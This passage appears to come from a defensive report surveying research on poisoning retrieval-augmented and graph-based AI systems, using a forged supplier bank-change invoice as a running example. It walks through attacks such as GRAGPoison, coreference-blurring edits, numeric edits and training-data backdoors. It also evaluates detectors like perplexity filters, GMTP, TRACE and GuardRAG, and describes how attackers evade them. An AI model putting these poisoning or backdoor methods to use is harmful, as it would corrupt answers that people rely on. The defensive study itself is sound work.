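In the construction study, published in November 2026, the model still saw true evidence alongside the planted passages. The study used LightRAG, an open-source system that retrieves both text segments and facts from a graph, to answer 150 questions about UK building regulations. With five planted passages per question, the attack succeeded on 33 of the 150 (22%). The system reliably retrieved planted text, and even a single planted passage appeared among the cited sources of every answer. But planted passages made up only about 42% of the sources cited, compared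 with nearly all of the texts retrieved in *PoisonedRAG*. The study also used a stricter test, counting an attack as successful only if the true value was missing from the answer. These differences, along with the choice of model, probably explain much of the gap between 22% and 97%.

A success rate of 22% understates the damage, because the correct value was missing from about 60% of the answers. Poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 percentage points, but the share of answers that used firm words such as "must" fell by only 4.3 points, so an employee who asks for Norvane's account can't judge the reply by its tone.

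Asking several models doesn't solve the problem if they all read the same poisoned text. Mohanty and colleagues compared the answers of three models from different companies. In conditions where nearly 99% of attacks succeeded, agreement between the models reached 0.96, where 1 is unanimity. Two models that read the same false invoice will both record 7730, so their agreement doesn't show that 7730 is correct.

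*ToxicRAG* (2026) points out that an attack succeeds only if the software retrieves a false claim and the model adopts it. An answer can mention a false claim in order to reject it, so Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, checked whether the model endorsed the claim. They also compared answers to the same questions with and without a defence, and found that defences stopped some attacks but caused some answers to contain the attacker's claim when the undefended system's answers had not.

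### When a false statement becomes a link in a graph

Some pipelines turn documents into a graph before anyone asks a question. A model reads each segment and lists the entities in it, such as companies and accounts, and the relations between them. Software then merges these lists, so that everything in the documents about Norvane is attached to one point in the graph. Microsoft's GraphRAG, a well-known example, also groups related entities and summarizes each group.

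A false link in such a graph can affect many answers. Suppose the thief controls a company called Norvane Supplies and plants a letter saying that Norvane Packaging now trades under that name. The system might then follow that link when answering questions about Norvane Packaging's bank account, contract and credit limit, although the letter mentions none of them.

Simple attacks work less well when a system retrieves from a knowledge graph. Liang and colleagues found that *PoisonedRAG* succeeded on 88% of questions in one collection with ordinary RAG but on 58% with GraphRAG. The model that builds the graph may leave out the planted claim. The search also favours entities with many connections, and a newly invented entity has few.

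Their own attack, GRAGPoison, targets the graph in three steps:

1. Work out which relations several questions depend on, and choose the smallest set of relations that covers all the questions.
2. For each one, plant text that states a competing relation and gives a reason for the change.
3. Plant further text that connects the false entity to others, so that the search ranks it higher.

For example, questions about how to detect the Stuxnet malware and how to mitigate it both depend on the technique it uses, so replacing that technique in the graph corrupts both answers. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average. Across four collections, GRAGPoison made the system give the attacker's chosen answer to 74% to 95% of the questions, compared with 58% to 68% for *PoisonedRAG*. GRAGPoison's best result in any setting was 98%. The attacker could work out the likely relations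 from the questions without seeing the graph.

### Changing a few words

An attacker who can edit a document may only need to change its existing text. Wen, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested two such attacks in *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs*.

In the targeted version, the attacker finds the part of the graph that matters most for a question, traces it back to the text and has a model rewrite a few passages. For *The Little Prince*, 93.1% of these attacks succeeded. The average edit changed 155 words, and the smallest changed 48. The researchers give the book's total as 94,496, but it has only about 17,000 words in English, so their figure may be a count of characters. If so, the smallest edit changed about 0.3% of the words rather than 0.05%, which would still be easy to overlook.

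The other attack doesn't need a false statement. A graph builder has to recognise that "Norvane", "the supplier" and "it" refer to the same company. The attacker makes such references slightly vaguer, so that the software treats one company as several and divides the facts among them. Each sentence still reads naturally and means roughly what it did before. Changing 60 words in a long Wikipedia article reduced GraphRAG's accuracy on questions about it from 95% to 50%. Swapping words for synonyms, without targeting these references, reduced it only to 85%. The researchers wrote just 20 to 30 questions per document, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but a fall of 45 points is too large to be explained by a few unlucky questions.

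Detectors that examined the text caught at most 12% of the changes in either attack. The second attack is even harder to detect than the change-of-bank notice. The error appears only when a model builds the graph, so someone who checked every sentence against the facts might find nothing wrong.

### Testing graph attacks on building regulations

The construction study compared attacks on text and on the graph within one system, using the same questions and scoring. Its author, Yingyan He, had predicted that the graph would be easier to poison, but the graph attack succeeded on 22 of the 150 questions and the text attack on 33.

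This is evidence against treating GRAGPoison's high success rates as typical, but it isn't a full replication. He deliberately left out the claim that the false relation was more recent, which was the most valuable part of the cover story in Liang and colleagues' tests. The gap between 22 and 33 was also too small to pass the study's own test for a reliable difference.

In three cases, He did use a claim of recency, planting a notice of a 2026 amendment that changed one value in the regulations. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that it had replaced the original. The main scoring method still recorded no successful attacks, because the answers included the true value, though only as the old rule. A builder reading them would follow the new rule, just as a clerk told that Norvane's account had changed from 2291 to 7730 would pay 7730.

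The study also found that blocking a poisoned passage may not remove what the graph builder has already extracted from it. LightRAG stores short descriptions of entities and relations without recording which document they came from. A few attacks still succeeded when a filter kept every planted passage out of the model's input. The full input for two such questions, captured three times each, contained the false claim in the graph's descriptions every time. A company that discovers a forged Norvane letter therefore has to delete the letter and rebuild the affected part of the graph.

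### Training a model on extracted text

A company may later train a model on its archive of invoices and records. Deleting a false document from the archive does not change a model that has already learned from it, and the company may have no simple way to find out what the model learned.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, studied how many poisoned documents it takes to plant a *backdoor*, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger phrase. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The training data for each model included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

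The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest models needed no more poisoned documents than the smallest, even though they had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text. For a 13-billion-parameter model, 250 documents amounted to 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the data, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

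The same pattern appeared in *fine-tuning*, the further training of an existing model, which a company with an invoice archive would be more likely to do. The backdoor made Llama 3.1 8B comply with harmful requests. Its success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, so a company can't count on a large archive to dilute the poisoned ones.

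The experiments don't show that 250 false invoices would be enough to teach every model the wrong account for Norvane. Producing gibberish after a trigger is simple and easy to measure, and the researchers don't know whether more complex behaviours need more examples. They didn't test false facts, which in an archive would also compete with genuine invoices giving the right account. They also didn't test whether backdoors planted in the initial training survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, a trigger made the model switch from English to German, and further training on clean text gradually weakened the effect. The largest model tested was also far smaller than today's leading ones.

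Even so, 250 documents isn't many for a supplier. One that sends an invoice every week would reach that number in about five years. A company that trains a model on its archive should leave out records it hasn't checked against actual payments. A model trained to extract account numbers should still take them from the invoice it is processing, and the company should check them against the number on file as usual.

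## Unusual tokens and irregular co-occurrences

Attacks produced by software sometimes contain unusual wording, though a false change-of-bank notice typed by a person may contain none. A pattern of tokens is anomalous if it is rare in some reference material, such as general English or the company's own archive. For example, an account number ending in 7730 is unremarkable in general, but it is odd next to Norvane's name if every earlier invoice gives one ending in 2291.

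### Where odd text comes from

The strangest text comes from attacks that automatically tune a passage so that search software retrieves it. HotFlip, a common method, repeatedly replaces tokens to bring the passage's embedding closer to that of the target question. This process doesn't reward coherence, so the result is often a run of unrelated words and word fragments next to a readable false claim. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, call these fragments "cheating tokens".

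Copying the user's question into a planted passage leaves a subtler sign. Mohanty and colleagues built a screen for new documents that checks for such copying, among other things. When they tested it on 500 poisoned documents that had plausible titles and no copied question, the screen let all of them through.

Some anomalies are in the characters themselves. Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, includes invisible characters and letters from different alphabets that look the same. If an invoice spelled "Norvane" with a Cyrillic "а", an employee would see the usual name, but a database would treat it as a different supplier. An invisible character inside a word can also stop a simple filter from finding that word.

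Software can test for these characters exactly, so they are the easiest anomalies to catch. It can remove invisible characters and flag words that mix alphabets. Persian and several Indian scripts use invisible characters to control how letters join, so a blanket ban would cause false alarms. The rule for the account field can be stricter, because an international bank account number contains only the letters A to Z and the digits 0 to 9. The pipeline can hold any invoice with other characters in that field, apart from spaces. This check won't catch the thief's account number if it is typed normally.

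### Perplexity

*Perplexity* measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. For a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁))

Each p is the probability that the model assigned to a token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had been choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

Suppose an invoice says "Pay to account 2291", and a model gives the three words probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.5. It can't guess the number, so it gives each of the 10,000 possible four-digit endings a probability of 0.0001. Treating the number as one token:

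perplexity = (0.5 × 0.25 × 0.5 × 0.0001)^(−1/4) = 20

The same line with the thief's number, 7730, also has a perplexity of 20. Four unrelated fragments with a probability of 0.0001 each would have a perplexity of 10,000, so a filter that flags high perplexity can catch machine-tuned text.

Kim and colleagues tested such a filter using GPT-2, an early language model, with a cut-off of 200. It removed at least 99.6% of the poisoned documents from two attacks that used HotFlip. A third attack had a language model choose words that were both natural and useful for retrieval. The filter removed between 2% and 87% of that attack's documents, depending on the document collection and the search model. *MIRAGE* (2025) reports the same contrast with a newer model. Machine-tuned strings stood out clearly, but the paper's own attack, which keeps the text coherent, did not.

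Small changes to an existing document are also hard to spot. The attack in *Someone Hid It* (2026) raised the perplexity of every document it altered, but most still scored below the 100 highest-perplexity documents in collections of about 50,000. A filter that removed those 100, or 0.2% of the collection, would miss most of the altered documents, though one that removed more might do better. Chang and colleagues found that their tuned passages initially had higher perplexity than clean text, but that an attacker who knew about the filter could easily lower it below that of clean text.

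### When poison reads more naturally than clean text

Perplexity filters do worst against fluent false claims. Mohanty and colleagues cite AUROCs of 0.25 on Natural Questions and 0.12 on MS MARCO for using perplexity to detect the original *PoisonedRAG* attack. Both are far below the 0.5 expected from random guessing, so the poisoned text usually had lower perplexity than the clean text.

The likely reason is that a language model wrote the false claims, and language models tend to write text that other language models can easily predict. Genuine web text contains more typing errors, fragments and unfamiliar names.

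Other studies, using different attacks, also found that poisoned text had lower average perplexity than clean text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) presents planted documents that make a system give fluent but useless answers. On Natural Questions, these documents had an average perplexity of 12.2, compared with 29.0 for clean text. The standard deviation for clean text was 101.1, so a few very strange texts probably inflate its average, and the gap between typical clean text and the poisoned documents may be smaller. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers planted in training data had an average perplexity of 7.8, while harmless answers averaged 14.1.

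### Reversing the test

If poisoned text is unusually smooth, a filter could flag low perplexity instead of high. This would turn the AUROCs of 0.25 and 0.12 into 0.75 and 0.88, but catching all the poisoned text would still produce many false positives. An AUROC of 0.88 means that when a clean text is paired with a poisoned one, the clean text is smoother in 12% of pairs. A cut-off loose enough to catch every poisoned text would therefore flag at least 12% of clean texts, or at least 25% on Natural Questions.

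Another objection, raised in *Beyond Explicit Refusals*, is that a reversed threshold would mistakenly flag the best-written texts, penalising the most reliable genuine passages. It would penalise invoices that use standard templates and payment terms, as well as letters that honest suppliers had drafted with AI. An attacker could get past it by writing a little less smoothly, so reversing the threshold doesn't fix the test.

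*Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more promising variation called RAGuard. It splits each retrieved text in two and compares the perplexities of the halves, because a tuned or copied opening may read differently from the claim that follows. It flags a text if the difference is extreme in either direction, if either half has very high perplexity, or if the text is unusually similar to the question.

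In tests against *PoisonedRAG* on Natural Questions, a filter based on whole-text perplexity flagged 59% of poisoned texts and 70% of clean ones. RAGuard flagged 96% of poisoned texts and 3% of clean ones. The researchers also report that RAGuard remained effective against two attacks designed to evade it.

However, the published similarity rule can't work as described. It flags any text more similar to the question than 97.5% of a random sample from the collection. In Natural Questions, it would flag about 67,000 of the 2.7 million texts, almost certainly including all 15 that the search retrieves, whether poisoned or not. The software that produced the results presumably worked differently, so a company would need to test its own version before relying on those results.

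### GMTP: checking the words that attract the search

Perplexity averages over a whole text, so a few strange words can get lost in a long document. GMTP, the method that Kim and colleagues propose, examines only the words that did most to get a document retrieved:

1. For each token, calculate the gradient of the document's similarity to the question, which measures how much the similarity would change if the token's embedding changed slightly. Keep up to ten tokens with the largest gradients.
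2. Hide each of these tokens in turn and have BERT, a small model trained to fill gaps, estimate the probability of the original token.
3. Average the five lowest probabilities.
4. Remove the document if this average is below a cut-off, set at a tenth of the usual average for relevant documents.

A word that helps a document get retrieved but doesn't fit its sentence is likely to be a cheating token. The average probability across five tokens was below 1% for poisoned documents and about 14% or higher for others. GMTP removed at least 96.7% of poisoned documents across three attacks, three collections and two search models, including the attack that often got past the perplexity filter. In one test, it reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 3.5%. Its false positive rate was about 5% or lower.

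That rate may understate the harm to retrieval. With one of the search models and no attack under way, GMTP reduced a standard measure of retrieval quality on MS MARCO by 25%, from 0.515 to 0.386. Removing 5% of documents at random would have reduced it far less, so GMTP probably removes relevant documents more often than irrelevant ones. A genuine document often matches a question because both contain a rare name, and rare names are hard to guess. BERT would be unlikely to guess "Norvane" unless the name appeared elsewhere in the same segment.

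GMTP also depends on the attacker having tuned the text. When Kim and colleagues tuned only one token per document in the *PoisonedRAG* attack, GMTP removed between 50% and 70% of the poisoned documents that the search retrieved. They didn't test naturally written false statements, and they expect GMTP may be less effective against them.

They point out that an attacker who doesn't tune the text can't be sure that the search will retrieve it. This uncertainty gives some protection in a collection of millions of documents on many subjects. It gives much less in a company's own files, where only a few documents may discuss Norvane's bank details and a search for those details would clearly match a false notice about them.

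### Pairs that don't usually occur together

The words in a false notice may all be ordinary, but their combination can still be unusual. *Pointwise mutual information* (PMI) measures how much more often two items, x and y, appear together than they would by chance:

PMI(x, y) = log₂ [P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))]

Suppose the company has 10,000 documents, and 100 of them mention Norvane. Five recent ones give the account ending in 7730, which appears nowhere else. The probabilities are 0.01 for Norvane, 0.0005 for the account and 0.0005 for both together:

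PMI = log₂ [0.0005 ÷ (0.01 × 0.0005)] = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6

A score of 0 means that the two appear together as often as chance predicts, so 6.6 is a strong association. But if the other 95 documents give the account ending in 2291, and that account also appears only with Norvane, that pair scores 6.6 too. When an account appears with only one supplier, its own frequency cancels out of the formula, so a high PMI can't distinguish the false account from the true one.

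Last month no document paired Norvane with 7730, and now five do, which is the irregularity. Software could flag a pair when its pointwise mutual information (PMI) differs sharply between new documents and the archive. But if Norvane really has changed banks, its next five invoices will produce the same jump.

A single false invoice would also produce a PMI of 6.6, but PMI is unreliable for rare items. If two spelling mistakes each appear only once in the 10,000 documents, and in the same document, their PMI is 13.3. Analysts therefore often ignore pairs that occur only once or twice, which would also exclude the single false invoice.

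For bank accounts, the company can avoid this problem by holding any invoice whose account is new for that supplier. This rule works on the first false invoice, but it requires a phone call for each genuine change. Co-occurrence statistics are more useful for finding patterns that nobody has written a rule for, such as one new account appearing on invoices from five unrelated suppliers. Even that pattern can be innocent, because some suppliers sell their unpaid invoices to a finance company, which collects the money into its own account.

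### TRACE: influential words that recur

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution*, look for a different kind of repetition. An attacker who plants several documents usually wants them all to support the same answer, so the words of that answer should strongly influence the model in each one. Their detector, TRACE, runs before the model answers, in two stages:

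1. In each retrieved document, find the five tokens that most affect the probability of the model saying "Yes, the answer is:". Ignore punctuation, very common words and words from the question. Join neighbouring tokens into phrases and keep any phrase that appears in at least four documents.
2. For each phrase, find the three tokens in each document that most affect the probability of the model producing that phrase. Raise an alarm if one of the phrase's own words is among them in at least three documents.

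These are the balanced settings, and the company can change the thresholds to catch more attacks or raise fewer false alarms. Both stages use gradients, so TRACE needs access to the model's internals. The tests used *PoisonedRAG* documents on three sets of questions. With the balanced settings, the average results for three small models were:

| Documents retrieved | Poisoned documents among them | Attacks flagged | Harmless sets flagged |
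| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 5 | 88.1% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 3 | 23.0% | 13.2% |
| 5 | 1 | 10.0% | 13.2% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% | 58.3% |
| 20 | 5 | 99.4% | 84.8% |

More documents give words more chances to recur by accident, and the thresholds stay the same, so the false positive rate rises. A company that retrieves more documents would have to raise the thresholds.

Even at 13.2%, if one question in 1,000 involved an attack like the one in the first row, only about one alarm in 150 would be real. Chen and colleagues therefore recommend TRACE as a first screen, followed by further checks on whatever it flags.

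### Harmless repetition and single documents

Legitimate documents often share text. Dozens of websites may publish the same press release, and every invoice from a supplier may carry the same payment terms. TRACE filters out a short list of common words, but not standard phrases in general.

To test how TRACE responds when clean documents agree with each other, Chen and colleagues assembled 17 sets of clean documents in which at least three passages supported the correct answer. TRACE raised a false alarm in 39% of the tests on these sets, and in most of those alarms the words it attributed to the attacker matched the correct answer. The sample is small, but the same problem appeared in ordinary document sets, where the correct answer accounted for about 40% of the false alarms.

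Suppose an employee asks for Norvane's account number and the system retrieves five genuine invoices, all giving 2291. TRACE looks for this pattern, even though it is the best evidence the company's files could offer. Five invoices giving a new account after a genuine change of bank would show the same pattern. TRACE's developers say that it detects influential agreement but doesn't determine whether the agreement is honest.

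TRACE looks for agreement between documents, which a single planted document cannot provide. With one poisoned document among five, it raised an alarm 10.0% of the time, slightly less often than when there was no attack, and identified the attacker's answer in only 0.4% of cases. Lowering both thresholds to two documents increased the alarm rate to 68.4%, but TRACE still identified the attacker's answer only 7.6% of the time, so most of these alarms probably had another cause.

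Chen and colleagues argue that this weakness matters less than it seems, because an attacker who gets fewer documents retrieved is also less likely to change the answer. The argument is reasonable for *PoisonedRAG*, which relies on outnumbering the true evidence. It doesn't hold for the CorruptRAG attack by Zhang and colleagues or for a false change-of-bank notice, because each can work with a single document.

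## Checks on the distribution of embeddings

TRACE has nothing to compare when there is only one false notice, but the notice still has a position among the embeddings that a RAG system uses for search. The system has already calculated these positions, so checking them for anything odd takes little extra computation. Some researchers who build these checks assume that poisoned text lies far from the rest of the collection. Others assume that poisoned texts lie unusually close to one another, because one attacker wrote them all to support the same answer.

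### Far from the centre or too close together

Both kinds of check can use *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Subtracting it from 1 gives a distance.

A centroid check averages the embeddings of the whole collection and measures how far each document's embedding, e, is from that average, ē:

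distance from centroid = 1 − cos(e, ē)

A cluster check compares the documents with each other. A simple version flags any group of three or more in which every pair, i and j, is closer than some threshold:

1 − cos(eᵢ, eⱼ) < threshold

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, but two are enough to show how the checks behave. Suppose each embedding is an arrow on a flat page, and the average of the company's archive (the centroid) points at 0°. A search for Norvane's bank details returns four genuine documents at −30°, −10°, 10° and 30°, so none has a cosine distance of more than 0.134 from the centroid (1 − cos 30°). The centroid check flags any document beyond 0.3, and the cluster check flags three or more documents within 0.005 of each other. The table shows the results when the search also returns other documents.

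| Also returned | Direction | Distance from centroid | Distance to nearest document | Centroid check | Cluster check |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One off-topic text | 80° | 0.826 | 0.357 | Catches it | Misses it |
| Three false bank notices | 18°, 20°, 22° | 0.049 to 0.073 | 0.0006 | Misses them | Catches them |
| One false bank notice | 20° | 0.060 | 0.015 | Misses it | Misses it |
| Three genuine invoices on one template | −21°, −20°, −19° | 0.054 to 0.066 | 0.0002 | Passes them | Flags them wrongly |

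The false notices are closer to the centre than two of the genuine documents, so any centroid threshold low enough to catch them would also flag those two.

### Why poison is seldom an outlier

An attacker wants the search to return the planted text, so its embedding has to be close to the question's, as the embeddings of genuine answers are. Kim and colleagues, who developed GMTP, warn that a filter relying only on embeddings can therefore mistake poisoned documents for relevant ones. They tested one such filter, which looks for embeddings of unusual length, and it removed less than 2% of the poisoned documents in eight of nine tests.

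Jung and colleagues tried both kinds of check on the same attacks. On one set of questions, the *PoisonedRAG* attack succeeded 61.6% of the time against Isolation Forest, a standard method for finding outliers, and 8.2% of the time against TrustRAG, which looks for tight groups. TrustRAG also has the model compare the documents with its own knowledge, so clustering alone doesn't explain its lower rate. Isolation Forest did better against attacks that use one short, fixed template, because a very short text can have an unusual embedding.

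### How much the collection matters

An outlier check also depends on what else is in the collection. *Semantic Chameleon* compared two collections, 67,941 posts from a computer security forum and 96,561 Wikipedia articles. The author made nine attacks on each. Every attack planted a pair of documents on a subject such as bypassing a login system, and needed the search to return both. The study tested the centroid check and three others:

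- **Keywords:** average how rare a document's words are in the collection, and flag documents with many rare words.
- **Co-retrieval:** group the results of many searches, and flag documents that keep appearing together.
- **Query pattern:** calculate what share of a document's appearances in search results come from sensitive questions, and flag documents with a share close to 1.

| Check | F1 on Wikipedia | F1 on the security forum |
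| --- | --- | --- |
| Distance from centroid | 0.182 | 0.014 |
| Keywords | 0.400 | 0.010 |
| Co-retrieval | 0.182 | 0.003 |
| Query pattern | 0.632 | 0.171 |

Words such as "bypass" and "injection" are rare in an encyclopedia but common in a security forum, where the planted documents blended in. All the scores are low partly because attacks were rare. Nine attacks planted only 18 documents, while a false positive rate of 0.1% would flag 68 harmless posts in the forum.

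The study describes these results as exploratory, and some of them conflict. It also reports that the keyword check caught 66.7% of attacks on the forum at that 0.1% rate, which implies an F1 score higher than 0.010. The general finding that the forum was harder to protect is more credible than the exact ratios.

An invoice archive resembles the forum. A false notice about Norvane's bank uses the same words as thousands of genuine documents, so a centroid check would be less likely to find it than to find a guide to bypassing logins that somebody had uploaded by mistake. The query pattern, the best of the four checks, would score both the true and false records close to 1, because the genuine record of Norvane's account also appears mainly when someone asks about bank details.

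Changing the search itself initially worked better than any of these detectors. When the search used only embeddings, both planted documents appeared in the top five results in 19 of 50 attacks on the forum. This never happened when the search also gave credit for exact keyword matches. But when the attacks targeted both embeddings and keywords, the search returned both documents in all 25 attempts. That test used a sample of 2,000 posts, so the planted documents had less competition.

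Only 20% to 44% of those attempts counted as successful in the study, depending on the weight given to keywords, because the planted documents often came up for harmless questions too, which would have made them easier to notice. A thief who needs only one payment might still accept the risk of being noticed.

### Looking for tight groups

Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *TrustRAG*, use a method called k-means to sort the retrieved documents into two groups, each gathered around its own centre. They remove a group if it is suspiciously tight and its documents share a lot of wording. They tested this step alone against *PoisonedRAG*, using Llama 3.1 8B, three sets of questions and five retrieved documents per question:

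| Poisoned documents among the five | Attack success with no defence | Attack success with clustering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 70% to 81% | 47% to 50% |
| 2 | 93% to 94% | 2% to 6% |

A single document can't form a tight group, and the wording rule leaves it, by design, for TrustRAG's second stage, which compares it with the model's own knowledge. That comparison would be little help with an account number.

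An attacker can succeed more often by planting fewer documents. CorruptRAG needs only one document per question, and Jung and colleagues found that it succeeded 30.0% of the time against the full version of TrustRAG. With ten documents per question, its success rate fell to 8.3%.

### GuardRAG

Jiao, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *GuardRAG*, present a more elaborate cluster check, which works in three stages:

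1. **Expand and remove duplicates.** Retrieve ten documents instead of five. If two have a cosine similarity of 0.98 or more, keep only the one that the search ranked higher.
2. **Group the rest.** Find the distance from each document to its nearest neighbour, sort these distances, and set the threshold in the middle of the largest gap between them. Then keep merging the closest groups until the remaining ones are further apart than the threshold. If the threshold would exceed 0.702, a limit based on typical clean documents, leave every document on its own.
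3. **Remove one group.** Score every group of three or more, and delete the one with the highest score.

The score favours groups that are relevant, large and compact:

suspicion = similarity to the question × log(number of documents + 1) ÷ average distance from the group's centre

In one example, the attacker planted five false passages about a footballer's award. Each was 0.32 to 0.36 from its nearest neighbour, while the other five documents were at least 0.61 from theirs. The largest gap ran from 0.362 to 0.611, which put the threshold at 0.486. The false passages formed one group, which GuardRAG deleted, and the model gave the right answer.

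The method relies on poisoned documents being closer to each other than to genuine ones. Jiao and colleagues measured this in 900 cases, covering three attacks and three sets of questions. The poisoned documents were closer to each other, on average, in 896 cases, and all the poisoned documents fell into a single group in 862.

The same measurements are evidence against the centroid assumption. For two of the attacks on the MS MARCO questions, poisoned documents were on average closer to the genuine documents than the genuine documents were to each other. In those cases, an outlier check might well rate the genuine documents as more suspicious than the poisoned ones.

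When attacks planted five documents per question, GuardRAG limited their average success rate across six models to between 0.8% and 16.2%, depending on the attack and the questions. It removed 87% to 100% of the poisoned documents and at most 10% of the genuine ones. For Llama 2 13B, an old model that is vulnerable to these attacks, it reduced the success rate of *PoisonedRAG* from 77–87% to 2–8%.

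### Attackers who spread their documents out

Jiao and colleagues also tested two attacks meant to avoid forming one tight group. The first split the five poisoned passages into a set of three and a set of two, with different content in each. GuardRAG reduced the attack's success rate from 76% to 6% and removed 99% of the poisoned passages. Because GuardRAG deletes only one group, both sets must nearly always have ended up in the same group, so this is a weak test of how it handles poisoned passages that form separate groups.

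In the second, stronger attack, the attacker wrote 15 passages and used GuardRAG's responses to choose five that were less concentrated but still easy to retrieve. GuardRAG removed 72% of these passages, and 23% of the attacks succeeded, compared with 77% without a defence.

Other cluster checks weaken similarly. Jung and colleagues replaced words in their planted documents to push the embeddings apart, which raised the attack's success rate against TrustRAG from 11.5% to 28.7%. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, tested their own cluster check, RAGDefender, against an attacker who made the planted passages as dissimilar as possible. RAGDefender reduced the attack's success rate from 97% to 15%. The tests differ too much to rank the three systems, but at least one attack in seven still worked in each test.

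Spreading out the embeddings of poisoned documents can make the text read badly. One of Jung and colleagues' examples begins plausibly but soon mentions "PowerShell Syndrome studies". Their documents had an average perplexity of about 400 under GPT-2, twice the cut-off in the perplexity filter described earlier, so such a filter might catch many of them. A thief who writes three different false notices by hand would avoid this problem, but nobody has measured how far apart the embeddings of such notices would be.

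### When honest documents agree

Like TRACE, cluster checks have trouble with genuine documents that agree. Jiao and colleagues tested GuardRAG on clean search results containing several paraphrases of correct passages. GuardRAG removed 35.6% of the genuine documents, and accuracy was 72%, compared with 90% for ordinary clean results. Near-identical copies did not reduce accuracy because GuardRAG's first stage had already removed most of them.

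GuardRAG can also delete true evidence along with the false. For a question asking which county the town of Macungie is in, five false passages and four true ones formed a single group. GuardRAG deleted all nine and left an advertisement for apartments. The model still answered correctly, presumably because it had learned the county in training.

Tests that use well-known facts understate the damage from removing too many documents, because the model can answer many of the questions from memory. Jung and colleagues tried TrustRAG on NeoQA, a set of questions about invented events that no model could have learned about in training. With no attack, TrustRAG removed 91.5% of the retrieved documents, and accuracy fell from 29.1% to 5.8%. Accuracy without any documents was 3.3%. On HotpotQA, an older set based on Wikipedia, TrustRAG removed only 12.8% of the documents, and accuracy fell from 49.1%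 to 43.7%. The model could answer 37.2% of those questions without any documents. A company's own records are more like NeoQA, because a model is unlikely to have seen them in training.

RAGDefender's rules could even help the thief. Suppose a search returns one false notice and four genuine Norvane invoices that share a template. For simple questions, RAGDefender splits the documents into two groups, here the invoices and the notice, and finds the five most prominent words across the set. If more than half of the documents contain at least three of those words, it treats the larger group as poisoned. The invoices would probably meet this condition because they share most of their wording, so RAGDefender would delete all four and leave the model with only the false notice. These rules also remove at least one document from every search, even when there is no attack.

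The rules make more sense when poisoned passages equal or outnumber genuine ones, the setting Kim, Lee and Koo had in mind. With four times as many poisoned passages as genuine ones, RAGDefender reduced the success rate of attacks on a Gemini model from 89% to 2%.

### The blind spot for edited numbers

An insider might change a number in an existing document instead of adding a new one. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, measured how far such edits move an embedding. The study used two embedding models, MiniLM and BGE, and 174 pairs of passages that differed only in a number, made from 12 texts in the style of US government guidance.

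Changing a tax deduction from $22,500 to $72,500 left the cosine similarity at 0.9998. With a detection threshold of 0.05 (a similarity below 0.95), neither MiniLM nor BGE flagged any of the 174 edits. At 0.02, MiniLM flagged one and BGE flagged three. The size of the numerical change made almost no difference. With MiniLM, the average shift was 0.0011 both for edits that changed the number by less than 1% and for those that more than doubled it. In 100 further pairs made from real tax guidance, the lowest similarity was 0.9974.

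Patil also offers a theorem to explain why this must happen. If a passage has n tokens and the edit replaces t of them, then:

change in embedding ≤ (t ÷ n) × B

B is the largest change in any one token's vector. An edit that replaced two tokens out of 200 could move the embedding by at most 1% of B, and any edit could go undetected in a long enough document.

The proof assumes that the embedding is the average of the token vectors and that only the vectors of the edited tokens change. The second assumption is false for modern embedding models. They use attention, so each token's vector depends on the tokens around it, and changing "22,500" also changes the vectors for "deduction" and "household". All n vectors can move, so the sum has n terms instead of t:

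change in embedding ≤ (n ÷ n) × B = B

The bound no longer contains the factor that made it small, so it no longer guarantees that an edit to a long document will be hidden. The theorem is also stated for any way of combining token vectors, but the proof covers only averaging, and some models use the vector of a single token instead.

Patil also proves that the ratio of the change in dollars to the change in the embedding has no upper limit. We learn little from this, because a dollar amount can change by any sum, while the distance between two embeddings is usually limited. Systems usually scale embeddings to length 1, so two of them can be at most 2 apart.

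There is a mismatch between the theorem and the measurements as well. The theorem concerns the straight-line distance between embeddings, while the measurements use 1 minus cosine similarity. For embeddings of length 1:

straight-line distance = √(2 × (1 − cosine similarity))

An edit with BGE's average similarity of 0.9979 has a straight-line distance of about 0.065, so a threshold of 0.05 on that scale would catch it. A threshold that strict might also flag many harmless differences, such as a new date or invoice number, but the study doesn't measure this.

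Even without the theorem, the measurements show that, for these two models and short official passages, changing a number barely moves the embedding, and a bigger change in the number doesn't move it further. Any check that looks for large shifts would therefore miss these changes. Other embedding models may behave differently, and the 174 pairs come from only 12 passages, so they are less varied than the total suggests.

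A separate study of larger models found similar results. In *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025) gave 13 embedding models questions such as who owns over 15% of a company, each with two answers that differed only in the number. The models placed the correct answer closer to the question 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. For amounts written with a comma, such as 3,035, they did about as well as guessing.

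Neither study tested account numbers, but changing 2291 to 7730 in a supplier record is the same kind of edit. The edited record's embedding would be almost identical to the original's, so a centroid check would not flag it and a cluster check would find no group.

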